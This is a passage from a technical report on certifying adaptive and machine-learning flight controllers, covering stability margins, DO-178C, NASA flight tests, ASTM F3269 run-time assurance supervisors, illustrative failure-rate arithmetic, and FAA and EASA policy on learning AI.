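Karl Åström, a control theorist, objected that the example feeds the controller the wrong kind of signal. If the target has enough slow variation, a condition called persistent excitation, the controller's parameters stay near good values. But an aircraft in cruise may hold a constant target for hours, and its designers can't choose the gusts and vibrations it meets.

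Researchers answered with several modifications:

- A dead zone stops the adaptation while the error is small. Here it would have to ignore errors of just over 0.5, a quarter of the target.
- Leakage, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović introduced as σ-modification, constantly pulls the parameters back towards zero. With a leakage rate of 0.05 per second, k settles near 1.2 instead of drifting, and the average output settles about 2% below the target.
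- Projection keeps each parameter inside limits that the designer sets in advance. Limiting k to 5 would leave this loop well short of instability.

Nguyen describes a basic trade-off in which such measures make the controller more robust but less accurate at following commands. He also warns that the system can still become unstable if the plant changes substantially. A limit of 5 on k is safe for this actuator, but a damaged actuator might need a lower one.

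### Margins for a controller that won't keep still

Rohrs's example undermines the usual evidence that a flight controller is stable. Engineers normally rely on two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where its gain is one. Dividing the phase margin by that frequency gives the time-delay margin, the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate. For the plant with the slow actuator and a fixed k, the margins are as follows.

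| k | Gain margin | Phase margin (degrees) | Time-delay margin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 108 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 43 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 17 | 0.024 |

Designers commonly ask for a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. The drifting controller passes easily at the start of the run but fails before the end, although nobody has modified it. Jacklin (2008) writes in the NASA study *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that gain and phase margins have no meaning for a controller that changes its gains as it runs, because the system is never constant.

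An engineer can still freeze the parameters and compute the margins at one moment, as in the table. Those margins leave out the adaptation, which is a second feedback loop around the first. The time-delay margin can include it, because that margin is also defined for nonlinear systems. The engineer simulates the controller with its adaptation running, inserts a delay, and lengthens it until control is lost. Nguyen shows that this margin shrinks as the adaptation gain rises, so a controller that learns faster tolerates less delay.

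A simulated time-delay margin is weaker evidence, though, than the margin it replaces. For a linear controller, one calculation covers every command and every starting point. The simulated margin applies only to the manoeuvres, starting parameters and length of run that the engineers chose, and a 45-second run would have missed the failure in Rohrs's example. Measuring margins in flight may help. Jacklin describes a NASA method for the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle. The method moved the elevator and rudder slightly at chosen frequencies and computed the stability margins from the response.

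Airworthiness law is less specific than engineering practice. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) point out that the American rules don't mention gain or phase margins. They require behaviour that a test pilot can observe, such as heavy damping of short-period oscillations across the range of operating speeds. An adaptive controller could meet such a rule during the test, but its parameters may change afterwards.

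### Software that does what its specification says

The same difficulty applies to software evidence. Under DO-178C, which succeeded DO-178B in 2011, developers turn the system's requirements into increasingly detailed software requirements, then into code, and trace every line of code back to a requirement. They test each requirement against an expected result worked out beforehand. For more critical software, they also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and decisions that the tests exercise.

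*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) traces the difficulty to civil certification's assumption that engineers can completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before the system operates. NASA commissioned the study from Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT).

Rohrs's controller goes unstable even though its code does exactly what the specification says, and it would still pass checks of traceability and structural coverage. The two lines of code that update p and k both trace to a requirement, and one short test executes them. That test gives 100% structural coverage, although k takes only a few of its possible values.

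Wilkinson and colleagues went through the objectives of DO-178C for an example adaptive flight controller and found several that are hard to meet. The controller's parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range holds infinitely many values, and no set of tests can cover them all. Testers often can't state the expected result either, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far. Reviewers can't tell from the code whether stability has survived the translation from system requirements to software. The longest time a calculation could take is even harder to establish, since it may depend on the learned values.

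The example controller is hard to certify because its behaviour depends on its history, and there are too many possible histories to test. This is a problem although the controller is deterministic and always does the same thing given the same inputs and learned parameters.

Engineers usually fall back on Monte Carlo simulation, running the system with many combinations of parameter values. Ten parameters with five test values each give almost ten million combinations. NASA therefore developed search tools such as RASCLE, which follows the direction in which stability falls fastest instead of sampling evenly. This finds failures with fewer runs, but it doesn't show that none remain.

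Adaptation also makes redundancy harder to use. Critical aircraft systems often compute the same command in two independently designed ways and compare the answers. Jacklin notes that two adaptive controllers might reach the same final state by different routes, so a disagreement along the way wouldn't show that either had failed.

DO-178B has no measure of whether a verification plan is good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers make that judgement, and they had no approved adaptive controller to compare with a new one. Some developers argued that ordinary methods could satisfy every DO-178B guideline for an adaptive controller, and Jacklin concedes that an applicant could write all the required documents. He divides the guidelines into 25 topics and marks only six as harder for adaptive systems, but those six include the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases.

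### Why authorities accept gain schedules

Airliners do fly with controllers whose gains change. In gain scheduling, engineers design a controller for each of many flight conditions and store the gains in a table. The flight computer measures the airspeed, altitude and configuration and looks up the matching gains. A table for 20 speeds, 15 altitudes and 4 flap settings has 1,200 entries, each a conventional controller with its own margins, simulations and flight tests.

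Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish scheduled from adaptive control by what causes the parameters to change. A schedule only selects from a finite, fixed list of parameters that engineers have already analysed, and it doesn't react to how well the controller is performing, so the ordinary methods of DO-178C cover it. The engineers still have to check the transitions between entries, because good margins at each point don't guarantee stability when conditions change quickly.

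A gain schedule can cover only the conditions that engineers have foreseen. Jacklin observes that the possible degrees of damage to a wing or a control surface are infinite. Authorities thus accept variation that engineers can list in advance, but the case for adaptation depends on conditions, such as this damage, that can't be fully listed.

### The F-15 that relearned its tail

NASA tested that case in the 2000s with a modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and neural networks that learned in flight added corrections to its commands. In one set of flights, the software held one of the two moving tail surfaces still, as if it had jammed. This mixed pitch and roll, so a command for one also produced some of the other. Test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with the learning on and off.

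In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) reported that learning generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

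A pilot is also an adaptive controller, who learns how the aircraft responds and adjusts his own gain to match while the network is changing that response. A stability proof for the network and the airframe doesn't cover the pilot. Nguyen lists the F-15 oscillations among the unpredictable effects of interactions between people and adaptive systems, and argues that the technology can't mature until designers include the human in the loop.

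NASA also used the F-15 to test a monitor called the Confidence Tool, which estimates statistically how far the network's output can be trusted at each moment. A monitor like this could switch off the learning before it did harm, but it provides no guidance on how to fly the damaged aircraft without that learning.

### Fast adaptation without the danger?

Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced L1 adaptive control in 2006. It was meant to remove the conflict between learning fast and tolerating delay. The controller estimates the unknown forces on the plant very quickly, but a filter passes only the slow part of the estimate to the actuators. Cao and Hovakimyan later proved that the time-delay margin stays above a fixed positive value however high the adaptation gain. NASA flew the method on an unmanned scale model of an airliner. Wilkinson and colleagues present it as a controller with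 guaranteed stability and fast adaptation, and they recommend such designs to applicants.

By then the claims for L1 adaptive control were in dispute. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control: Stability, Robustness, and Interpretations*, argued from simple examples that its filter worsens performance and the bounds on robust stability compared with the standard design. They also warned that very high adaptation gains make the equations numerically delicate and the system less robust to dynamics the model omits. Ortega and Panteley (2014) stated their objection in the title of their paper, *L1-Adaptive Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control and Does Not Perform Better than the PI*.

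One can see where that comes from in a plant with one state. Let x be the deviation from the target, and suppose that it obeys

ẋ = −ax + u + σ

where σ stands for everything unknown. If the estimator is infinitely fast, it knows that σ = ẋ + ax − u. The controller wants u = −σ but reaches it through a filter of bandwidth ω, so u̇ = −ω(u + σ). Substituting for σ gives u̇ = −ω(ẋ + ax), and hence

u = −ωx − ωa∫x dt + constant

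This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to the current error and to the error accumulated over time. It is among the oldest and most common designs in industry, and its gains, ω and ωa, never change.

Supporters of L1 control accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. In 2014, Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström compared L1 control with standard adaptive control. They argued that as adaptation speeds up, an L1 controller approaches a linear controller that engineers can build and that has a known delay margin, while a standard adaptive controller loses its robustness. They see this predictable limit as a benefit of the L1 architecture.

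Both sides may be right about certification. A controller that behaves almost like a fixed linear one is easier to approve, because ordinary margins apply to it. But an applicant could then submit the linear controller instead and avoid the argument about learning. The derivation also assumes that the effect of u is known and that the actuators have spare capacity, and a damaged aircraft may meet neither condition.

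### Ten years of the same gaps

In 2008, Jacklin wrote that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. Nguyen repeated this in 2018 and listed five gaps from Jacklin's paper: design requirements, proofs of stability, benchmark simulations, monitoring during operation, and a plan for certification. The repetition is evidence that the field had moved slowly.

Adaptive controllers are hard to certify partly because the learning can go wrong even when the controller is performing well. As the error approaches zero, the measurements contain less information and more noise. Jacklin explains that the learner may then fit its parameters to the noise and diverge. Engineers can stop the learning when the error falls below a threshold, but they usually find that threshold by trial and error. Under DO-178B, however, they are expected to define their tests and pass criteria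 before they write any code.

The NASA and FAA studies differ on the best source of evidence. Jacklin doubts that Lyapunov proofs will ever be enough. They depend on a model that damage may invalidate, and they show that the error eventually shrinks but not how soon. Few certification officials can follow the proofs. He makes a similar criticism of barrier certificates, which are related to control barrier functions and prove that a system never reaches an unsafe region. He expects detailed simulation to provide most of the evidence.

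Wilkinson and colleagues conclude instead that there are too many possible learned states for testing to be the main evidence. They want engineers to derive safety properties for the whole system, express them mathematically and use software tools to prove that the design and the code preserve them. They believe this approach fits the existing regulations, but they name two techniques it needs that did not yet exist. One would divide the learned states into a small number of classes whose members behave alike, so that testing one member would cover the rest. The other would measure how much of the learned state space the evidence covered, as structural coverage does for code.

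Rohrs's example is a reason not to rely on proof or simulation alone. The proof was valid, but it assumed a plant that differed from the real one. A simulation of the real plant would have revealed the drift only if someone had chosen a disturbance that caused it and run the simulation long enough.

Both studies also suggest narrowing the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues would restrict each learned parameter to a range that engineers have verified, and have a monitor revert to a fixed value if the learner goes outside that range. This is straightforward when the learner only fine-tunes an estimate to save fuel, but an aircraft needs that less than it needs a controller that can rebuild itself after damage. In that case, they concede, it may be impossible to set safe limits or provide a backup.

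Another way to limit the problem is to leave the adaptive controller off until something breaks. In the FAA report's example, the pilot or a health monitor switches it on. Rushby rejects this idea in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, arguing that nobody can certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one. An automatic switch has to recognise damage that its designers couldn't describe, and if it activates by mistake, an unproven controller takes over a healthy aircraft.

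Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, also questions whether a standard like DO-178B suits adaptive systems. Such standards work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, and less well where designs change too quickly for experience to build up. He looks instead to argument-based methods such as the safety case, in which the applicant makes claims about the particular system and gives evidence for each. Jacklin also sees a role for safety cases, but warns that neither an argument that the developers followed every best practice nor compliance with DO-178B necessarily shows that the system is safe.

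### A business jet that learned in the air

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology have since flown a Cessna Citation II business jet with a learning controller that started with no model of the aircraft and no prior training. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) write that they believe it was the first online reinforcement-learning controller to fly on an aircraft in the large-aeroplane certification category.

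It learned in three steps. A thousand times a second, it fitted a simple linear model to recent measurements:

Δx_next = FΔx + GΔδ

where Δx is the latest change in the aircraft's motion, Δδ is the change in the control surfaces, and F and G are tables of numbers that the controller estimates. Twenty times a second, it used this model to improve its estimate of the total future cost of being in each state, which it assumed to be a quadratic function. The cost counted errors in following the commanded rate of pitch or roll, plus the use of the controls. Finally, it calculated the change in control surface position that would make this cost as small as possible and added it to the current position.

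The team chose this method over other kinds of reinforcement learning partly because it has few parameters and engineers can interpret them. Nguyen had recommended the same kind of simplification. G, for example, includes an estimate of how strongly the elevator affects the pitch rate, and an engineer can see whether it is plausible.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prepared the flights. They first ran the controller against a detailed model of the Citation that had been validated against earlier flight data. They replaced the controller with the C code that would fly and checked that it behaved the same. They then ran that code with a real-time version of the aircraft model, and later connected the code to the real aircraft's sensors and actuators on the ground.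 During the flights, engineers watched live data from the controller.

They wrote 15 requirements and tested 11 of them. Among the 11 were accurate tracking, repeatable results, stable learning over longer manoeuvres, and low sensitivity to noise and delay. They didn't test the other four:

- acceptable learning in turbulence and wind
- limits on overshoot, response time and steady error
- adaptation after an engine failure
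- handling qualities, or how the aircraft feels to a pilot

The test conditions were also gentle. The controller handled one axis at a time, while the surfaces for the other axes stayed in their trimmed positions. A computer generated the commands and kept the changes in airspeed small. The team simulated failures by extending the flaps and landing gear, which changes how the aircraft responds. Pilots know those changes well and can reverse them, unlike the changes caused by a damaged wing.

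Measured against the five gaps, the flights made uneven progress.

| Gap | What the Citation work added |
|---|---|
| Design requirements | A written list for one controller, though several entries ask only for "acceptable" behaviour |
| Proof of stability | Nothing general; the team says that no established analytical method exists |
| Benchmark simulations | A validated model of one aircraft |
| Monitoring in operation | Live data for engineers, who had to judge it themselves |
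| Certification plan | A worked sequence of tests from desktop to aircraft, for research flights |

The progress has mostly been in testing. A team can now take a controller that learns in flight, put it through the same stages as conventional software, and fly it safely. But Konatala and colleagues still describe adaptive flight control as uncertified for American airspace. They also left the interaction between the pilot and the learning controller out of their work, although the F-15 had run into trouble there.

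## Can a certified supervisor replace certification of the learned controller?

One way round these difficulties is to certify only a small, fixed supervisor, to the assurance level required for the hazard. Engineers could then replace the learned controller, or let it learn in service, without a new approval. This works only if the supervisor can be certified by ordinary methods and the aircraft stays safe enough however the controller changes.

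### The ASTM standard

ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, turned this idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It uses the term "complex function" for anything that hasn't gone through accepted aviation design assurance, such as a neural network or a part made for cars. Designers must surround the complex function with four components and assure each of them:

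- The input manager rejects invalid data and compares independent measurements with one another, using known models of how the aircraft behaves.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both, and decides which source should be in control.
- One or more recovery functions supply a safe alternative command.
- The switch passes on the command from exactly one source at a time.

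The designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor switches control to a recovery function. The gap between the threshold and the outer bounds must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.

A supervisor that corrects commands doesn't fit neatly into this Simplex design, because part of the corrected command still comes from the complex function. A designer could treat the supervisor as a recovery function, but recovery functions are allowed to accept only assured data, so the nominal command would have to go through the input manager first.

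The standard also requires a calculation of coverage, the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The designer must ensure that the aircraft operates only in these conditions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers must fill any gap in coverage with new monitors and recovery functions or forbid operation in it.

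They also say that the supervisor's components need the same assurance level as the function they limit. If a controller's failure could destroy the aircraft, the supervisor needs the highest level.

One of the standard's worked examples, contributed by an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A supervisor bounds the autopilot, and a pilot who can disconnect it is the second line of defence. In another example, a neural network adapts an experimental aircraft's controller, and a human safety pilot stands by in addition to the supervisor.

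For changes after certification, ASTM's aim is more modest than the full proposal's. The 2021 edition is meant to let designers upgrade the complex function with minimal further changes to the approval.

### How far the FAA accepts it

FAA staff helped write F3269, but that doesn't mean the FAA has accepted it. The FAA can formally announce that it accepts an ASTM standard as a way to comply with a rule, as it did for the remote identification of drones in *Acceptable means of compliance; notice of availability*. There seems to be no such notice for F3269. An applicant can still propose the standard for a particular aircraft, but would have to persuade the authority that it is enough.

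Research the FAA has published since then doesn't settle the matter. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed run-time assurance and other ways to reduce the risks of machine learning. Its recommendations include new standards and certification processes specific to AI, so it evidently didn't find that supervisors make these unnecessary.

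A month later the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study of a hypothetical neural network that lines an aircraft up with the runway centre line after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) assume the system needs the highest assurance level and warn that existing standards may not be adequate for it. They instead base their safety argument on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specification captures what people need, correctness means that the product meets the specification, and innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as an alternative route to approval, but the study states that it isn't FAA policy.

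### Taxiing with badly trained networks

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, based a demonstration on the 2017 edition of the standard. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a neural network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft is steered using this estimate. The team deliberately trained versions of the network badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon.

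Three monitors estimated the distance from the centre line without using the network. One used satellite navigation, another used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and the third used inertial sensors. The supervisor used the estimate with the highest confidence to predict where the aircraft would stop, then chose whether to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, which helped determine when normal taxiing could resume.

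In the cases shown, the supervisor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. These cases are evidence that the design can work, but the published slides don't give the numbers of runs, failures or needless stops needed to estimate how often it does.

The stated goal is to develop the standard until the FAA agrees that operators may change the complex function and its associated avionics and sensors without recertifying the vehicle. The proof of a barrier function supports only part of this goal, because it holds for any nominal command but assumes accurate state estimates. A new camera could degrade both the network and the image-processing monitor, so engineers would have to re-examine the supervisor.

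Cofer also asks whether the monitors and the fallback can be easier to verify than the network. The fallback here is simple because a taxiing aircraft can stop, but the monitors are more complex because they combine three kinds of navigation and a rule for choosing between them.

### Multiplying failure rates

The appeal of a supervisor is easiest to see in numbers, which in what follows are purely illustrative. Suppose that a learned controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and that the supervisor fails to stop one dangerous command in a million. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens at a rate of

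10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This is the one-in-a-billion figure that commercial aviation applicants must meet. The controller alone would miss it by a factor of a million.

Suppose that both components use the same speed sensor, and that once in 100,000 hours it reads far too low, undetected. The controller approaches the lorry too fast, and the supervisor computes too short a stopping distance and does not intervene. This fault alone causes accidents at 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the target. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event defeats both protections. Making the supervisor's software a thousand times more reliable would barely change the total accident rate.

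A second speed sensor helps because the input manager can compare the two readings. But ice or a shared design fault can affect both sensors in the same way. If one fault in a hundred does this, such faults still occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The Collins monitors have such links. The image-processing monitor corrects the satellite position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two. If the image-processing monitor mistakes a crack in the tarmac for the centre line, its error can spread to both of the others, so the three monitors do not detect errors independently.

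Distribution shift affects the learned controller's failure rate. A worn part may fail at a roughly steady rate, but a network fails whenever it meets a situation it handles badly. In an example from Cofer (2023), formal analysis found that a collision-avoidance network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at a minimum distance. The failure rate of such a network depends on how often that situation comes up, and a new route or a retrained controller can change the rate suddenly.

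If dangerous commands become 100 times more frequent, the accident rate rises by the same factor, to 10⁻⁷ per hour. The cause of the shift may also weaken the supervisor. In rain, the controller encounters scenes it wasn't trained on, while the supervisor uses the wrong braking limit. If the supervisor then misses one dangerous command in 1,000, the accident rate reaches 10⁻⁴ per hour.

| Illustrative case | Dangerous commands per hour | Share the supervisor misses | Accidents per hour |
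|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| With a shared sensor fault | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Distribution shift in the controller | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| The same shift, also affecting the supervisor | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying average failure rates can understate the accident rate. Suppose it rains 1% of the time, and the first row of the table applies the rest of the time. Averaged over all hours, the controller issues a dangerous command about once in 500 hours, and the supervisor misses about one in 90,000. Multiplying these averages gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour. The true rate is 10⁻⁶, nearly 50 times higher, because most of the dangerous commands come in the hours when the supervisor is more likely to miss them.

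### How much credit can a changing controller earn?

The calculation assumed that the controller would be dangerous only once in 1,000 hours, a figure that would come from tests of one version. Hook and others, cited by Nagarajan and colleagues, argue that a safety case needn't treat the complex function as a complete black box and can take partial credit for assurance it has already undergone. Engineers could earn that credit again after retraining by repeating the tests, but a controller that learns in service loses it with the first update.

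Operators could watch how often the supervisor intervenes and go back to an older version of the controller when the rate jumps. In the example, interventions would go from one in 1,000 flight hours to one in ten, which operators of a fleet of 100 aircraft would notice within about an hour of flying. Monitoring the rate limits how long a bad version stays in use, but it doesn't bound how dangerous the next version may be. It also wouldn't reveal a controller that has become dangerous in a way the supervisor can't detect.

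The authority can therefore give little credit to a controller that is free to change, and has to judge the supervisor as if the aircraft always needed it. The supervisor, with its sensors and computer, then has to meet the 10⁻⁹ per hour requirement by itself. The rule that the supervisor needs the same assurance level as the function it bounds already suggests this, since the level depends on the harm a failure could do, not on how rarely the controller is expected to fail.

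Testing can't establish such a figure directly. To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor misses no more than one dangerous command in a million, it would have to catch about three million representative ones in testing without a miss. The roughly 1,600 recoveries in the Auto GCAS trials could support a figure no better than about one in 500, even if every one succeeded. Most of the evidence has to come from the supervisor's design, so the design has to be simple enough to analyse.

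### Hazards that no constraint describes

A barrier function can prevent only what its designers have written as a limit on the state. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, ran into this problem when they tried to apply the US military's airworthiness criteria to a neural controller with a command-correcting supervisor. They found two criteria in the relevant sections that a complex network could hardly meet directly, so they built arguments from the supervisor's theory instead. Their argument only partly satisfies the criterion that engineers evaluate the software for its contribution to hazardous events, because it covers only the hazards that the supervisor's constraints rule out.

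Some hazards can be expressed as constraints with a little more work. For example, the supervisor can guard against running out of fuel by requiring enough fuel to reach an alternative airport. Other hazards are hard to express this way. A controller may misunderstand an instruction from air traffic control, or respond to the pilot in a way that sets off an oscillation, while every number on the list stays within limits.

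Defenders of the proposal can reply that the applicant should address such hazards separately, through requirements on the controller. This is reasonable for a frozen controller, but the evidence for meeting those requirements no longer applies once the controller changes. The controller can therefore change without approval only if constraints cover all the serious hazards of its function.

### When there is no safe fallback

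Unlike a taxiing aircraft, one in the air can't stop, and its best fallback may depend on the engine, the weather and what lies below. ASTM requires a recovery function's output to be available when the monitor selects it, but that output is of little use if the aircraft can no longer carry it out.

The standard addresses this with the coverage calculation, which rules out operation wherever no fallback works. The German Aerospace Center applied this reasoning in a design for a cargo drone that flies low over unpopulated land. If the drone crosses its geofence, the supervisor ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. Losing the drone is acceptable there but wouldn't be with passengers aboard.

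Designers can get a good fallback by giving up some of the uses that made the learned controller attractive. For example, the supervisor may no longer cover an aircraft after unexpected damage, even though an adaptive controller might still be able to land it.

### Needless interventions

A supervisor can avoid missing danger by intervening very early, but interventions carry their own risks. Suppose, for illustration, that it needlessly halts a taxiing aircraft once in 100 hours, and that one in 100,000 of these halts ends with another aircraft hitting the halted one. The supervisor would then cause 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, 100 times the target. If real danger arises once in 1,000 hours, ten of every eleven interventions are needless, and crews may start looking for ways to switch the supervisor off.

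The standard recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching. Graded responses also help, such as the slow command in the Collins design or the small corrections of a barrier function. But the number of interventions also depends on the controller. A new version that taxis closer to the edge of the runway will trigger more interventions even if the supervisor is unchanged. If the safety case relies on a low intervention rate, the new version still needs testing.

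### From the proof to the code

The theorem is about equations, and the program that the aircraft runs can fail to provide the protection even when the mathematics is right and the code appears to match it. Suppose that the car's speed sensor drops out for a moment and its software reports the special value "not a number". The supervisor uses this value to compute its limit on acceleration, so the limit is also "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether a command is greater than such a limit is false. A program that replaces the command only when it is greater than the limit will therefore let a full-throttle command through.

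F3269 gives a check for this value as an example of what the input manager might do. Other gaps are harder to list. For example, the optimisation may have no solution. When this happened in one of the drone experiments described earlier, the software passed on the nominal command.

Rowanhill and colleagues answer the objection by listing the evidence each step needs. Peer reviewers and the authority would check that every constraint expresses the right requirement. Engineers would test the supervisor's equations against a more detailed simulation, set bounds on the expected disturbances, such as wind, and document the delays and the control rate. Experts would review the derivation of each barrier function, and mathematical analysis would show that a single command can satisfy all the barriers at once. Further simulations would measure how closely the vehicle follows its commands and test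 difficult cases.

Collins narrowed the gap in another way, by using software to turn formal specifications into code for the monitor selector and for the part that orders a slowdown or a halt, together with a proof that the code meets the specifications. This removes many programming errors, but the specifications can still be wrong and the sensors can still give misleading readings.

These are good replies for a fixed supervisor. The work is expensive, but engineers do it once and can reuse it for every later controller, as long as the vehicle, its sensors and its uses stay the same.

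### When the supervisor adapts

Certifying the supervisor instead of the controller no longer saves work if the supervisor also learns, because each update would invalidate its tests and proofs, as happens with the controller. The FAA (2024) told its research advisers that its guiding principles also separate learned AI from AI that is still learning.

F3269 allows bounds and thresholds that change, but the designer has to determine them during design. A stopping distance that grows with speed qualifies, because the formula is fixed. If the supervisor re-estimates the braking limit from its own measurements, an authority would have to approve the learning rule and every value it could produce. This may be manageable for a single number in a narrow range, but nobody has shown how to do it for a neural network that retrains twice a second, as in the Neural Barriers experiments.

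Learning can also create a new common cause of failure. If the controller and the supervisor both learn from the same faulty speed sensor, they will both overestimate how well the brakes work.

Enforcing fixed worst-case limits as well would restore the proof, but the vehicle could then never brake later than those limits allow, whatever it had learned.

### Checking every input instead

Another approach certifies the network's answers directly and needs no model of the vehicle's motion. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. ACAS X chooses its advice, such as "climb" or "turn left", from tables that are too big for current aircraft computers. A neural network can compress these tables, but it gets some entries wrong. A safety net is a small table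 of exactly those entries. The system checks the safety net first and uses the network's answer only if it finds no entry there.

To build the net, the researchers ran the trained networks on every point of the original tables and stored each wrong answer.

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
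| Points the networks got right (average) | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Each combined system agrees with the original table at every point and needs far less memory than a pure table, which would take at least 4,096 MiB. The system would still agree with the table if its network were worse, because the safety net would store more corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every point meets several of the European regulator's objectives for machine learning without any statistical estimate of how well the network generalises.

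The guarantee covers the grid points. Between them, the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. An earlier study by other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions, but for a more restricted problem. The test systems are also much smaller than the real one. The version that gives turning advice assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full system would have about 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792.

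The networks were frozen, but the method could cope well with retraining. At the speed measured on a desktop processor, rechecking all 36.5 million points would take about half an hour, and a program could rebuild the safety net without human judgement. This is possible only because a table already holds the right answer for every point. A controller that learns in service is supposed to handle conditions for which nobody has worked out the right answers, so there is no table to check it against.

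## What do aviation authorities let a system learn in service?

A manufacturer that retrains a neural network on the ground can ask an aviation authority to approve the new version. Neither the American nor the European authority yet has a comparable way to approve a network that changes itself in flight. Most of what they have written on the subject since 2024 is plans, drafts and proposals, so this could still change.

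### Where the authorities draw the line

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same while the aircraft operates, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. The distinction matters to the FAA because the designer directly controls a learned algorithm but not one that adapts in use.

The designer of a learned system must show that it is safe before it enters service. Existing regulations require equipment to do its intended job without creating an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for learned AI. The detailed software guidance isn't adequate, because nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights back to requirements as DO-178C expects for code. After approval, the designer monitors the system under the same continued-safety programme as the rest of the aircraft. The designer may also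 collect flight data, retrain the network and install an update, but every new version needs its own safety assurance.

The FAA writes that qualifying each version of a learning AI isn't possible, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. It says new regulations might require active monitoring and recurrent certification, but it doesn't develop either idea. It calls methods for learning AI "a lower priority" and expects them to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. For highly critical learned systems, it thinks internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years.

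The roadmap doesn't define the boundary between ordinary estimation and learning. A network that updates all its weights is plainly learning AI, but a supervisor that only re-estimates a braking limit may not be. An adaptive controller with a few dozen gains could be classified either way, and an applicant would have to settle the question with the FAA for that project.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act. The agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Engineers must train models offline and introduce new ones through controlled, documented changes.

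SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry bodies that write aviation standards, are taking the same approach in the joint machine learning standard they are drafting, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first issue will cover only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' presentation to the FAA, explains that excluding online learning limits the risk.

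### Reinforcement learning before approval

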